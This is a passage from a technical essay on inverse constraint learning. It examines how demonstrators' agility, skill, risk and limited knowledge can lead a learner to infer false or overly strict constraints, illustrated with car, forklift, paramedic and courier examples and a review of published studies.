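They first consider a demonstrator so agile that its tube equals the failure set F. They conclude that a less agile system can use the learned constraint without becoming too cautious. This follows from their lemma, since the new system only has to avoid F and will compute how to do so.

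However, the weaker car's controller must account for the car's own braking limits. Suppose the car inherits the stronger car's constraint, which permits 20 m/s at 40 m from the wall. If the controller checks only whether the current state is permitted, the car may enter that state. Even with full braking, it would then break the inherited constraint 10 m from the wall, still doing about 13 m/s, and crash. A controller that plans the whole trajectory using the car's own braking limits would slow down earlier, so the inherited constraint is harmless unless the controller treats every permitted state as safe.

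They conclude that a constraint transferred the opposite way, from a less agile demonstrator to a more agile system, will be too cautious. This holds for the two cars. If the stronger car inherits the weaker car's constraint, it has to start braking 50 m from the wall when it could have waited until 25 m, which adds 1.25 seconds to each stop. The constraint can even make a task impossible. A stronger car that starts at 20 m/s and 40 m from the wall has already broken the inherited constraint, although it can still stop safely.

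Last, they argue that a recipient less agile than a moderately agile demonstrator will again be too cautious, because it must stay out of the demonstrator's tube and also avoid every state from which it couldn't be sure of doing so. They correctly note that these two sets of states together include the recipient's own tube, and infer that the recipient will avoid some states from which it could have stayed safe.

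But this doesn't follow, and under their own assumptions it is false. If the less agile system can stay safe from a given state, it can follow some path from there that avoids failure forever. The more agile system has all of the less agile system's controls, so it could follow the rest of that path from any point along it. Every state on the path is therefore safe for the more agile system too, and none is in its tube. The inherited constraint permits the entire path, so it rules out none of the less agile system's safe behavior. The argument also holds with disturbances, as long as both systems face the same ones.

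In the two-car example, the weaker car must keep v² at or below 8d to avoid ever entering the stronger car's tube, which is the same limit it must keep to avoid the wall.

Together, the three cases show that when one system's controls include all of the other's, the recipient avoids the larger of the two tubes. It becomes too cautious only if the demonstrator was less agile, and it loses reward only if its best path would have passed through the states between the two tubes.

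Many pairs of systems don't fit this pattern, because each can do something the other cannot. Suppose the demonstrator steers sharply but brakes weakly, and the recipient steers poorly but brakes well. The recipient might be considered less agile overall, but in front of a wall too wide to steer around, it could stop from states in the demonstrator's tube, so the inherited constraint would make it too cautious. Errors in a learned constraint can have the same effect, for example if the demonstrations miss a region that is safe for both systems. A less agile recipient may therefore still be too cautious in practice, but not for the reason Qadri and colleagues give.

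### Could the published transfers have exposed the problem?

Anwar and colleagues successfully transferred constraints from the four-legged Ant to Point and to a copy of Ant with two disabled legs. Neither transfer was likely to reveal excess caution inherited from a weaker demonstrator, so the results are not strong evidence against this theory, though they seem to conflict with it.

The researchers disabled the copy's legs by fixing the torque on the leg motors at zero, which the intact Ant could also do. The recipient's controls were therefore a subset of the demonstrator's. By the argument above, a correctly learned constraint should not make such a robot more cautious, however large the demonstrator's tube is.

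The other recipient, Point, has a completely different body. Most of the 113 numbers that describe Ant's state have no counterpart in Point, so Anwar and colleagues retrained the constraint using only Ant's position on the floor. This removes most of what the tube would add to the boundary, namely states that are close to it and moving towards it too fast. A classifier given only positions can't separate these from slow, safe states at the same place. If Ant sometimes goes near the boundary slowly, the classifier has to treat that place as safe, so it learns a constraint close to the boundary itself.

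The test was otherwise demanding. Point earned reward for circling the origin at a distance of 10, and the constraint, a boundary at x = −3, blocked part of that circle. The measurements could also have revealed excess caution, because a robot that avoids too much earns less reward.

Qadri and colleagues similarly suggest, as a general remedy, learning constraints from features that don't depend on the system's dynamics. They compare the failure set to a reward function and the tube to a value function, which gives the total reward a particular system can be expected to collect from each state. A reward function often carries over to a new system, whereas a value function depends on what the old system could do. However, a learner that uses only positions will miss genuine speed limits as well as excess caution about speed. Qadri and colleagues also propose combining constraints from several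 bodies.

Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) repeated both transfers in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a new method and ten random seeds instead of five. Their method did slightly better than that of Anwar and colleagues, and much better than two others. These results make it more credible that a learned boundary can work for several robots. But the demonstrator, the recipients and the boundary were the same as before, so the repetition has the same limitation. Baert and colleagues say that current benchmarks use relatively simple constraints, which often just rule out certain locations.

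*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the dynamics directly. It compares storing what a learner has inferred as a hard constraint, which rules out a state completely, with storing it as a penalty subtracted from the reward. Suppose a dangerous route earns 2, a safe one earns 1, and the demonstrator takes the safe one. A penalty of 1.1 explains this choice because it reduces the dangerous route to 0.9. If the dangerous route earns 2.1 and the safe one 0.9 in a new environment, the same penalty leaves the dangerous route at 1.0, and the learner takes it. A hard constraint would still rule it out.

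Yue and colleagues prove that a hard constraint keeps the learner away from actions that would have earned extra reward by breaking the rules in both environments. This guarantee doesn't cover actions that are dangerous only in the new environment, such as continuing at 20 m/s at 40 m when the weaker car is given the stronger car's constraint.

They also bound how much reward an inferred constraint can cost in a new environment. The true constraint must be the same in both environments, and the policies must visit every permitted state often enough. The loss is then at most

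ε = (2/η) · max{ d² sin²(θ) / 2, 2ε₁/σ }

The angle θ measures how much the old and new dynamics differ and is zero if they are the same. The number d measures the error in the inferred constraint, ignoring differences that could not affect behaviour under the new dynamics. The loss caused by the new reward under the old dynamics is at most ε₁, and η and σ are constants.

If the inferred constraint is exactly right, d is zero and changing the dynamics does not increase the bound. If it is wrong, the bound can grow as the difference in dynamics grows. Qadri and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect an error whenever the demonstrator needs room to stop, because the learner then recovers the tube instead of the failure set, which is the true constraint. The bound doesn't show whether the resulting policy will be too cautious or not cautious enough.

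The main experiments by Yue and colleagues used four small grids. The agent made a random move 5% of the time in the original environments and 10% of the time in the new ones, where it also earned a larger reward at the goal. The transferred hard constraints led to policies that were safe and earned about as much as the expert, while the transferred penalties led to violations. This is good evidence for storing a rule as a hard constraint. But the agent had the same moves in both environments and could change direction in a single step. It had nothing like a braking distance, so these grids could not show what happens when a learner inherits a constraint from a demonstrator with weaker brakes.

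The clearest signs of a problem come from an experiment that changed the robot's load but not the robot. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, simulated a robot that carries an object on a tray without letting it tilt more than 15°. They collected 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, then tested the learned constraints with both the bar and new objects in 6,000 simulated environments. Three earlier methods, including that of Anwar and colleagues, did much worse with the new objects than with the bar. Jang and colleagues' method succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials.

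The failures could occur because the tube depends on the object. The 15° limit is the same for every object, but how fast the tray can move before an object is sure to tip depends on the object's shape and weight. A constraint learned with the bar may therefore be too strict for one object and too lenient for another.

Jang and colleagues argue instead that the earlier methods mix the goal of the original task into the constraint, which then interferes with a new task. Their method separates the two. In another test, they found that the constraints from earlier methods were strongly correlated with the task reward, while theirs was not. Both explanations could be partly right, and the tray experiment can't distinguish between them. The success of their method does show that transfer can still work when the dynamics change. A real robot arm using the method also carried a T-shaped object after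 learning only from a bar.

A direct test of excess caution would need a demonstrator with fewer abilities than the recipient and a constraint that can depend on speed or heading as well as position. The recipient's best route would also have to pass through states that are safe for it but not for the demonstrator. Using Qadri and colleagues' two cars, a researcher could learn the constraint from the less agile car, train the agile one to obey it, and set a goal whose fastest route passes close to the obstacle. Comparing the agile car's reward with that of an identical car trained to avoid only the true obstacle would show how much reward is lost to the inherited constraint.

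## What if the demonstrator could try the action but would probably fail?

A forklift driver can steer through a narrow gap between two rows of shelves or take a longer aisle around them. The forklift fits through the gap and no rule forbids using it, but the driver sometimes hits a shelf. A nominal model can represent the driver's degree of skill by giving the action a probability of success, p, which is 0 for an infeasible action and 1 for an action that never fails.

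Suppose getting through the gap earns a reward of 10, taking the aisle always earns 4, and crashing earns −50 because the shelves hold glassware. If a driver gets through the gap with probability p and otherwise crashes, the gap's expected reward is 10p − 50(1 − p), which exceeds 4 only if p is above 0.9. A driver with p = 0.8 can expect −2 from the gap. If this driver always chooses the option with the higher expected reward, the recordings will look exactly like those of an expert driver in a warehouse that bans forklifts from the gap.

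A learner can infer slightly more from a Boltzmann-rational driver. With β = 1, a driver with p = 0.8 takes the gap on about one trip in 400, whereas a driver who obeys a ban never does. More trips therefore provide some evidence, which they could not do for a locked gate, but the evidence accumulates very slowly. Even if the learner knows p and β exactly, a hundred trips by the aisle multiply the odds of a ban by only 1.3, and a thousand multiply them by 12.

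A learner that overestimates the driver's skill reaches the wrong conclusion much faster. If it assumes p = 0.95, it assigns the gap a value of 7 and predicts that the driver will use it on 95% of trips. Each trip by the aisle then multiplies its odds of a ban by 21, and three trips multiply them by more than 9,000.

This error matters more when the penalty for crashing is larger. Overestimating p by 0.15 overstates the gap's value by 9 points if the penalty is 50, but by only 2.25 points if it is 5. The learner therefore needs its best estimates of skill where failure does the most damage, which is also where a real rule is most likely. A bad estimate can be worse than none. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that inferring their rewards from a wrong model of their choices could be less accurate than making no inference.

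### Changing the cost of a crash

If the penalty for a crash is L, the gap is worth trying when p is above (4 + L)/(10 + L). Suppose the warehouse replaces the glassware on the shelves with cushions, reducing the penalty to 5. The threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The driver with p = 0.8 can now expect 7 from the gap and starts using it, while a strict ban would still keep an obedient driver in the aisle.

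However, people also weigh many rules against what is at stake. A driver may accept a fine when the delivery is urgent enough. A manager who bans forklifts from the gap when the shelves hold glassware may not mind them when the shelves hold cushions. The table shows what several drivers would do if each always chose the better option.

| Driver's chance of success | Rule about the gap | Beside glassware | Beside cushions |
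|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | Aisle | Gap |
| 50% | None | Aisle | Aisle |
| 100% | Strict ban | Aisle | Aisle |
| 100% | Fine of 8 for each use | Aisle | Aisle |
| 95% | Fine of 4 for each use | Aisle | Gap |
| 100% | Ban only beside glassware | Aisle | Gap |

If the driver switches to the gap when cushions replace the glassware and crashes do less damage, the learner can conclude that the driver knows about the gap, can attempt it and is not strictly banned from using it beside cushions. There may still have been a rule against using it beside glassware. If the driver stays in the aisle, the learner can conclude much less, because a ban, a large fine or a success rate below 60% would each explain that choice.

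Raising the reward for getting through would be a poorer test than lowering the penalty for crashing. If the reward were 20, the driver with p = 0.8 and no rule would use the gap beside glassware, but so would the perfect driver who faces a fine of 8. Lowering the crash penalty leaves the perfect driver's choice unchanged, unless the rule depends on the damage. Both tests also assume that p, the chance of success, stays the same, but it would differ if the driver steered more carefully past glassware than past cushions.

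### How far do people stay from a penalty?

Laboratory experiments have measured how people allow for their own inaccuracy. In 2003, Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy introduced a task in which a person must quickly touch a target circle that partly overlaps a penalty circle. Touching the target earns a bonus, and touching the penalty circle incurs a loss. People in a hurry rarely touch exactly where they aim, so someone who aims at the centre of the target will sometimes hit the penalty circle. The most profitable aim is therefore to the side of the centre away from the penalty circle, and it is further from the centre for people whose touches scatter more.

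People shift their aim in this way. In *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, the penalty circle appeared above, below, left or right of the target, and participants aimed roughly directly away from it when touching it carried a penalty. *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood* compared where adults aimed with the point that would have earned them the most, given their own precision. A line fitted to the actual and best aim points had a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 0.01, while perfect adjustment would give 1 and 0. Adults also kept further away when the penalty was larger, as the forklift driver does. The best aim points explained only about 52% of the variation in the actual ones, so the agreement was looser in individual cases.

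A learner that ignored this scatter would infer too large a forbidden zone. For a simple example, suppose a touch x mm to the right of a line earns 10 − x points, and a touch to the left of it loses 20. Touches scatter around the aim in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Aiming 1 mm further right costs one point on every touch that lands to the right of the line. But it also moves some touches across the line, and each of these earns about 10 points instead of losing 20. The best distance m from the line balances the two effects:

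Φ(m/σ) = (30/σ) · φ(m/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ(m/σ) is the probability of landing to the right of the line. For σ = 1 mm the best aim is 2.2 mm from the line, and for σ = 2 mm it is 3.8 mm. If the penalty falls from 20 points to 2, the less precise person's best aim moves to 2.8 mm from the line.

A learner that assumes every touch lands where the person aims will predict that both people aim right beside the line, where the score is highest. Because they aim farther away, it will infer a forbidden strip 2.2 mm wide from one person and 3.8 mm wide from the other, although every touch to the right of the line is allowed. A robot with σ = 0.2 mm could safely aim about 0.6 mm from the line. If it avoided the wider strip instead, it would score about three points less per touch.

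The most direct evidence that skill causes the extra distance comes from experiments that change how precise people's movements appear while keeping the penalty area the same. *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* (Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe, 2026) describes earlier work in which people chose less risky aims when altered feedback made their movements look more variable than they were.

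It is less clear that people choose the best distance. Wolf and colleagues report that some studies found nearly optimal aims, while others found poor ones even after long training. According to *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, showing people how variable their own movements are doesn't correct a poor aim.

Wolf and colleagues asked 120 people to look quickly at a bar where one half earned points and the other lost them. Gains and losses both grew towards the middle, and the losses were twice as large. The participants who saw their score after every eye movement came closest to the best aim. A learner could therefore know a person's precision exactly and still wrongly predict how much margin they leave from the losing half, because that also depends on what the person has learned from feedback.

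Precision is also hard to measure. Wolf and colleagues recorded 300 eye movements per person in each half of the experiment, but they could see only where the eyes landed, not where the person had aimed. If the aim drifts, the total spread of the landing points overstates the person's variability. Measuring the spread around a moving average of neighbouring trials can understate that variability. They therefore calculated a range for the best aim rather than a single value.

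### Constraint inference when outcomes are uncertain

Scobee and Sastry's formula for the probability of a trajectory is exact only if the outcome of each action is certain. They expect it to remain a good approximation when random outcomes have little effect on the demonstrator's behaviour. That condition does not hold for the forklift driver, who avoids the gap only because of the risk of a crash.

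Scobee and Sastry's appendix suggests a way to handle random outcomes, which assumes that demonstrations include only runs that respected the constraints. Suppose a crash counts as a violation, and a driver who gets through the gap with probability p = 0.8 tries it on 50 of 100 trips. The ten trips that end in a crash drop out, which leaves 40 through the gap and 50 by the aisle. Scobee and Sastry adjust the model to fit the remaining trips, so that the gap never leads to a crash and the expected share of trips through it falls from 50% to 44%. The adjusted model predicts the recordings correctly, but a learner can't estimate the driver's success rate from recordings that leave out every failure.

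McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, handle random outcomes more fully. They value each action by its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it might lead to, because the demonstrator has to choose before knowing the outcome. They also replace the strict ban on a state x with a chance constraint:

P(next state is x | current state, action) ≤ ψ(x)

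If ψ(x) is 0, the demonstrator may take no risk of entering x, and if it is 1, there is no constraint. The learner usually sets ψ(x) to the highest risk of entering x that the demonstrator accepted. An accidental crash would rule out a constraint on crashing under Scobee and Sastry's original method, but it doesn't here, because the learner uses how likely the crash was when the driver chose the gap.

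This method can distinguish low skill from a rule if the learner is given the driver's chance of success and the penalty for a crash. With p = 0.8 and a penalty of 50, the nominal model predicts that the driver will avoid the gap even without a constraint, so adding one hardly improves the prediction. If the learner omits the penalty, it assigns the gap a value of 8 and predicts that the driver will use it on 98% of trips. It then infers a constraint and sets ψ to 0, because the driver never accepted any risk of a crash. McPherson and colleagues interpret ψ as the demonstrator's risk tolerance, but this driver would accept a 20% risk of hitting cushions.

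A wrong estimate of skill also distorts ψ when the driver does use the gap. If the true risk is 20% and the learner assumes 5%, it will infer that the driver tolerates a risk of only 5%.

McPherson and colleagues tested their algorithm on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid, where each move went in a random wrong direction 10% of the time. They gave the algorithm this rate. By its fifth choice it had found the true constraints, but the sixth was a false one at the edge of the area the demonstrator had visited.

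The test was not designed to separate caution from a rule. The true constraints allowed a 25% risk of entering a forbidden cell, but a slip took the demonstrator into any particular neighbouring cell only about 1.4% of the time. The demonstrator could therefore walk right past a forbidden cell without breaking the constraints, so its unreliable movements gave it no reason to keep its distance.

### Limits on the average

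Another way to allow for accidents is a soft constraint, which limits the average cost over many runs. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a limit of three units of energy. One run can use four units if other runs use few enough to keep the average at three or below.

Their algorithm, like the one Qadri and colleagues analyse, alternates between finding the best policy and penalising what that policy does, but it also keeps the demonstrator's average cost within a fixed limit. If going through the gap always succeeds in the learner's simulator, the policy will use the gap, and the algorithm will raise the gap's cost until the policy takes the aisle. The result is the same whether the demonstrator avoided the gap because of a ban or because of frequent crashes.

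Gaurav and colleagues expect a problem of this kind when demonstrations are suboptimal. They hypothesise that their method would learn alternative constraints under which those demonstrations become optimal. The driver with p = 0.8 is making the best choice available, but a learner that overestimates the driver's ability will judge that choice suboptimal and explain it with a constraint.

They also applied the method to recordings of motorway traffic, to infer which combinations of speed and following distance drivers avoid. The learned constraint may include the extra room that drivers with slow reactions leave, as well as what the rules require.

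Under a soft constraint, a driver's behaviour can depend on skill and a rule jointly, so that their effects can't be separated. Suppose the warehouse pays for all damage but requires each driver to cause no more than 0.5 points of it per trip on average. For a driver with p = 0.8, each use of the gap beside glassware causes 10 points of damage on average, so the driver can use it on up to 5% of trips. Beside cushions the average damage is 1 point, and the driver can use the gap on up to half of all trips. The rule makes this driver use the gap less where a crash would do more damage, but a driver who never crashed could use it on every trip.

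The learner should in this case copy the limit on damage, not how often the driver uses the gap. A learner with p = 0.95 would cause 2.5 points of damage each time it used the gap beside glassware, so it could use the gap on 20% of trips, four times as often as the driver it watched.

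## What if the demonstrator did not see or know about the option?

People act on what they believe, so a forklift driver who could get through the gap every time may still avoid it. A new driver may not know that the gap leads anywhere. Another may think the forklift is too wide, and a third may think a ban still applies when the manager lifted it a year ago. All of them take the aisle, and a learner that assumes they know the warehouse infers a ban that does not exist.

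A demonstrator's ignorance can also hide a real ban from the learner. If a new driver goes through the gap without knowing that a rule forbids it, the learner counts the trip as evidence that the gap is allowed. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm rules out the ban after just one such trip.

A learner that allows for ignorance would be less sure that the gap is allowed. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to a ban and assumes that one driver in five wouldn't know about a ban. If everyone who thinks the gap is allowed uses it, and nobody else does, a trip through the gap has a probability of 20% under a ban and 100% without one. After one trip, the probability of a ban falls from 50% to 17%, not to zero. More trips by the same driver would leave it at 17%, because they would all stem from the same belief. A trip by a second driver, who learned the rules separately, would lower it to about 4%.

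The table shows what several drivers would do if they never crashed and always chose the option they believed was better. As before, the reward is 10 for getting through the gap and 4 for taking the aisle, and the penalty for crashing is 50 beside glassware or 5 beside cushions.

| Driver's mistake | Beside glassware | Beside cushions | Learner's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know that the gap leads anywhere | Aisle | Aisle | Infers a false ban |
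| Thinks the forklift can't fit | Aisle | Aisle | Infers a false ban |
| Thinks a rule forbids the gap | Aisle | Aisle | Infers a false ban |
| Expects to crash one time in five | Aisle | Gap | Infers a false ban beside glassware |
| Doesn't know that a rule forbids the gap | Gap | Gap | Misses a real ban |

Replacing the glassware with cushions exposes only the exaggerated fear of crashing. Measuring the driver's skill can even make the learner's mistake worse. If the learner knows that this driver never crashes, it values the gap at 10 and, with β = 1, expects the driver to use it on 99.8% of trips. Each trip by the aisle then multiplies the odds of a ban by about 400. If the learner used the driver's own estimate, an 80% chance of success, each trip would hardly change the odds. To explain the driver's choices, the learner needs the driver's estimate of the success rate, even if that estimate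 is wrong.

### A demonstrator who cannot see through walls

Sometimes a learner can work out what the demonstrator knew from where the demonstrator had been. Suppose a paramedic has to reach a patient 30 m to the north, and a long wall stands halfway. The paramedic can see both ends of the wall but nothing behind it. If nothing is behind it, the route is about 40 m round the left end and about 44 m round the right, so the paramedic goes left. At the corner the paramedic sees a second wall, and getting round it makes the rest of the walk 30 m instead of 20 m. Going back to the right-hand end would take even longer, so the paramedic carries on and walks 50 m in all.

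A learner that assumes the paramedic had full knowledge will misread this path, because the 44 m route was open. For example, Chou and colleagues' 2018 method would infer an obstacle on the right-hand route, because that route was shorter and the paramedic could have followed it.

*Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) instead models what the demonstrator could see. The demonstrator is a point moving on a flat floor. It sees in all directions but not through obstacles, and it remembers everything it has seen. It plans the shortest path round the obstacles it knows about, follows that path a little way and plans again, so in effect it treats unseen space as empty.

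They prove that such a demonstrator changes its plan only at the end or corner of an obstacle. If it turned anywhere else, it could have seen part of the new route a moment earlier, and cutting straight across to that part would have been shorter. The recorded path is therefore a series of straight lines, and the learner needs to check the demonstrator's plans only where these lines meet.

The learner then tests a candidate path that a robot might take through the same space. It looks for a layout of obstacles that leaves both the candidate path and the recorded path clear. The layout must also give the demonstrator a reason to have walked exactly as recorded.

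To find one, the learner draws lines outwards from each survey point, a place where the demonstrator took in useful information. The lines divide the floor into cells and show which cells hide others from view. The learner considers chains of neighbouring cells that might contain an obstacle. It quickly tests a chain by treating the whole chain as an obstacle, which makes the alternative routes as long as any obstacle in that chain could make them. If an alternative is still shorter than the demonstrator's path, no obstacle in the chain can explain that path. If no combination of chains passes, the candidate is "certainly unsafe".

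If some combinations pass, the learner discards those in which one obstacle would hide another that the demonstrator must have seen. It draws specific walls inside the remaining cells and works out the demonstrator's best plan at each corner, given what was visible by then. As soon as one layout reproduces the recorded path, the learner labels the candidate "possibly safe". The full search may never end, so Knuth and colleagues also wrote a faster version that stops after a set number of attempts and returns "undecided".

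In the paramedic's case, the learner can be certain that the straight line north is unsafe, because if it were clear, the paramedic would have seen the patient and walked straight there. The learner can't conclude that the right-hand route is unsafe, because the true layout, in which that route is clear, also explains the recorded path. A second visit would tell the learner more, because a paramedic who remembers the second wall would expect to walk 50 m on the left and 44 m on the right, and would go right.

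Knuth and colleagues tested the faster version on a simulated house, where the learner had one recorded path and no map. In each of 50 trials, they generated 100 random candidate paths. On average, the method classified 64 as certainly unsafe and 14 as possibly safe, and left 22 undecided, taking about two seconds per path. Only about 5 of the 14 possibly safe paths were clear in the true house, though this number varied widely between trials. A robot would therefore often find a possibly safe path blocked. Knuth and colleagues suggest that it could then turn back and try another, which is reasonable if turning back takes little effort and bumping into something does no harm.

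They also simulated a scouting robot that made two trips, one after the other. A ten-hour search found five combinations of cells, three of which produced layouts consistent with both trips. The researchers then planned paths between 5,000 random pairs of points, choosing paths that crossed as few of the sampled layouts as possible. The share of paths that avoided the true obstacles tended to rise as they sampled more layouts.

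The verdict "certainly unsafe" is reliable only if the method's assumptions hold. Obstacles must consist of straight lines, and each must touch a corner of the recorded path. If the house contains a free-standing screen, the learner may leave out the layout that explains the path and reject a clear route. A cautious paramedic who avoids rooms they can't see into would also cause errors, because the method assumes that demonstrators treat unseen space as empty. The method also can't represent a no-entry sign on an open doorway, because its obstacles always block both sight and movement.

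### A demonstrator who misjudges what actions do

A demonstrator can see everything relevant and still be wrong about what its actions will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate these beliefs from behaviour. They assume that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, but calculates the value of each action from its believed dynamics T instead of the real dynamics:

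Q(s,a) = Σ T(s′ | s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum is over possible next states s′. R is the reward for the move, V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The learner can't estimate T from recordings of what happened after each action, because the demonstrator may have expected something different. Instead, it uses tasks whose rewards it knows, and adjusts T and Q together until the recorded actions are likely and the equation approximately holds.

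One task is rarely enough for the learner to work out what the demonstrator believes each action does. If the demonstrator is heading for a single target, the learner can explain any action by supposing that the demonstrator thought it led straight there. With several targets, the learner has to find one set of beliefs that explains the movements towards all of them. Reddy and colleagues also try assuming that the demonstrator only expects outcomes that some real action could produce, which suits a demonstrator who has mixed up the controls.

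Their simplest test used a 7-by-7 grid, where any of the 49 squares could be the target. The simulated user was confused about what the buttons did, so pressing "left" might move it down. The estimates of the user's beliefs became more accurate with more tasks, and the beliefs were much easier to recover when the confusion was the same in every square than when it varied. In another simulation, the user thought the arrow keys set an object's speed, when they actually changed its speed and the object kept moving. The method correctly recovered the user's belief that inertia doesn't exist.

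Reddy and colleagues then used the estimated beliefs to infer what users wanted. A standard method failed to recover the reward when it assumed the user understood the buttons, but succeeded when it used the user's estimated beliefs. Estimating beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first from tasks with known rewards. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone doesn't separate what people want from how they plan.

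In the study with people, 12 participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task. The model that best explained their play had a slower game speed than the real game, as if the participants underestimated how strongly gravity and the engines would act.

The researchers then used this model to assist the players. Whenever a player pressed a button, the software inferred where the player expected the spacecraft to go and fired the thruster that would bring it closest to that point in the real game. Successful landings became significantly more common and crashes significantly less common. Participants' average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions also rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

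This is good evidence that the estimated model is useful, but weaker evidence that the participants believed it. The researchers could not check the estimate directly because nobody knows what the participants really believed. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would help a player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too slowly. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to think through.

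To use this approach on the forklift driver who expects to crash one time in five, a learner could record errands in warehouses that it knows have no rules about gaps. In warehouses where an unknown ban might apply, it could mistake the driver's obedience for a fear of crashing.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Often no such errands are available, and the learner has to infer everything from the same behaviour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this by considering several explanations at once. They model how much a person values each outcome, what the person believes about the world, how random the person's choices are and how much the person favours immediate rewards. The learner gives each combination of these a starting probability and updates it by Bayes' rule.

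In one of their examples, a person walks to a donut shop although another branch is nearer. The person may prefer the farther branch or not know that the nearer one is open. Or they may have set out for a vegetarian café and given in to temptation on the way. A constraint learner that assumed full knowledge and no preference between the branches would have to infer a rule against going to the nearer one.

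In another example, a person takes a long route to the café while a noodle shop nearby is closed. They may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, or they may have been avoiding a donut shop. So the learner's inference about their tastes depends on what it thinks they believed. The route suggests that they like noodles if they were sure the noodle shop was open, but gives no information about that if they didn't think it was open.

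Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judgments by asking 31 people to explain the donut route and 40 to explain the café route, without saying whether the walker knew the area. For each route, the people's three most common types of explanation were also the three that ranked highest in the model. Explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences ranked above those based on temptation. This shows that people readily consider ignorance as a reason for odd behaviour. It is limited evidence that the model matches human judgment, because the model compared only four types of explanation, and agreeing on the top three only requires agreeing on which came last.

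Another experiment was about temptation rather than false beliefs. Fifty people saw a person choose the donut shop twice and the café once, and 54% of them judged that the person preferred the café. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so it is not clear that most people would agree with the model. Even close agreement would not show that the people or the model were right, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgment.

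Errors in estimated beliefs and preferences can also offset each other. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal that looked for food in two boxes, with coloured signals that hinted at whether food was there. The animal was wrong about how often food appeared and disappeared. From 5,000 time steps, their method recovered its beliefs and its costs for moving and pressing buttons fairly well. The remaining errors offset each other because expecting more food makes the animal open the boxes more often, while a higher cost of pressing the button makes it open them less often. Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce these errors. But if an animal never opens one of the boxes, a strong belief that it is empty, a high cost of opening it, or a prohibition would each explain this.

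### When does a choice show that someone noticed an option?

Economists have a test for this that doesn't require a model of what the person can see. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, consider a person who notices only some of the available options and picks the one they like best among those. Let S be the available options, Γ(S) the ones the person notices and c(S) the one they choose. The test relies on one assumption:

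If y is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S) = Γ(S without y)

In other words, removing an option that the person hasn't noticed doesn't change what they notice. Suppose the person chooses x from the set S, but chooses something else when y is removed. If they hadn't noticed y, they would have noticed the same options without it and chosen x again. So they must have noticed y, and they must prefer x to y because they chose x when they had noticed both.

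Suppose the courier takes the corridor when the corridor, the yard and the stairwell are all open, but takes the stairwell when the yard is closed. Closing the yard changed the courier's choice, so they had noticed the yard, and ignorance does not explain why they didn't use it. They may have avoided it because it is slow or because they think a rule forbids it. The second trip also shows that the courier can use the stairwell, but not why they took the corridor on the first. They may like the stairwell best and notice it only when the yard is closed, perhaps because a diversion sign points to it. Or they may like the corridor best and have overlooked it on the second trip.

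The test can show that someone noticed an option, but not that they missed it. If the building closes the stairwell and the courier keeps taking the corridor, the courier may never have noticed the stairwell, or may have noticed it and preferred the corridor. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that when a person's choices are fully consistent, an observer can't tell whether they considered every option or only the ones they chose. This is a serious limitation for constraint inference, which usually relies on demonstrators who choose consistently. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator might also change their choice once by chance, so the learner would need to see the change repeatedly.

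The assumption is plausible for someone who doesn't know the option exists. It also holds for someone who considers only the three cheapest suppliers, because removing a more expensive one doesn't change which three are cheapest. It can fail if closing an option draws attention to another. For example, if workmen block a stairwell the courier never noticed and put up a sign to the yard, the courier may switch to the yard.

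The courier's choices among three routes could never show the learner that the assumption was wrong. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) note in *Limited attention and models of choice* that the model can explain every possible pattern of choices among three options, and 37.5% of the patterns among four.

### What the learner must know about the demonstrator's senses

All of these methods except the test of attention depend on what the demonstrator could perceive, and a mistake about this can produce a new false constraint or a false belief.

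| Method | What the learner must know | A mistake that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Knuth and colleagues | The field of view, what blocks it, where the demonstrator gained information and what it remembers | If the demonstrator sees only ahead, the learner may think it saw an open door behind it, and infer that the door was blocked |
| Reddy and colleagues | That the demonstrator perceives the same state that the learner records, such as the spacecraft's speed | A player who misreads the speed seems to have a wrong belief about gravity |
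| Evans and colleagues | How likely each observation is in each situation, such as whether people can see from the street that a shop is closed | If people can tell only at the door, a learner that thinks otherwise will look for another reason why someone walked up to a closed shop |
| Wu and colleagues | The signals that the demonstrator actually received, with little further noise in its senses | Noise that nobody recorded looks like a wrong assumption about the food |
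| Masatlioglu and colleagues | Nothing about the senses, but how attention changes when an option disappears | A switch prompted by a new sign looks like evidence that the person had noticed the closed route |

A learner with complete knowledge of the demonstrator's senses could still misjudge which options the demonstrator knew about, because people can look straight at something without noticing it or understanding what it lets them do. A courier who has passed the stairwell door a hundred times has seen it, but may not know that it leads to the office.

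## What does each mistake cost?

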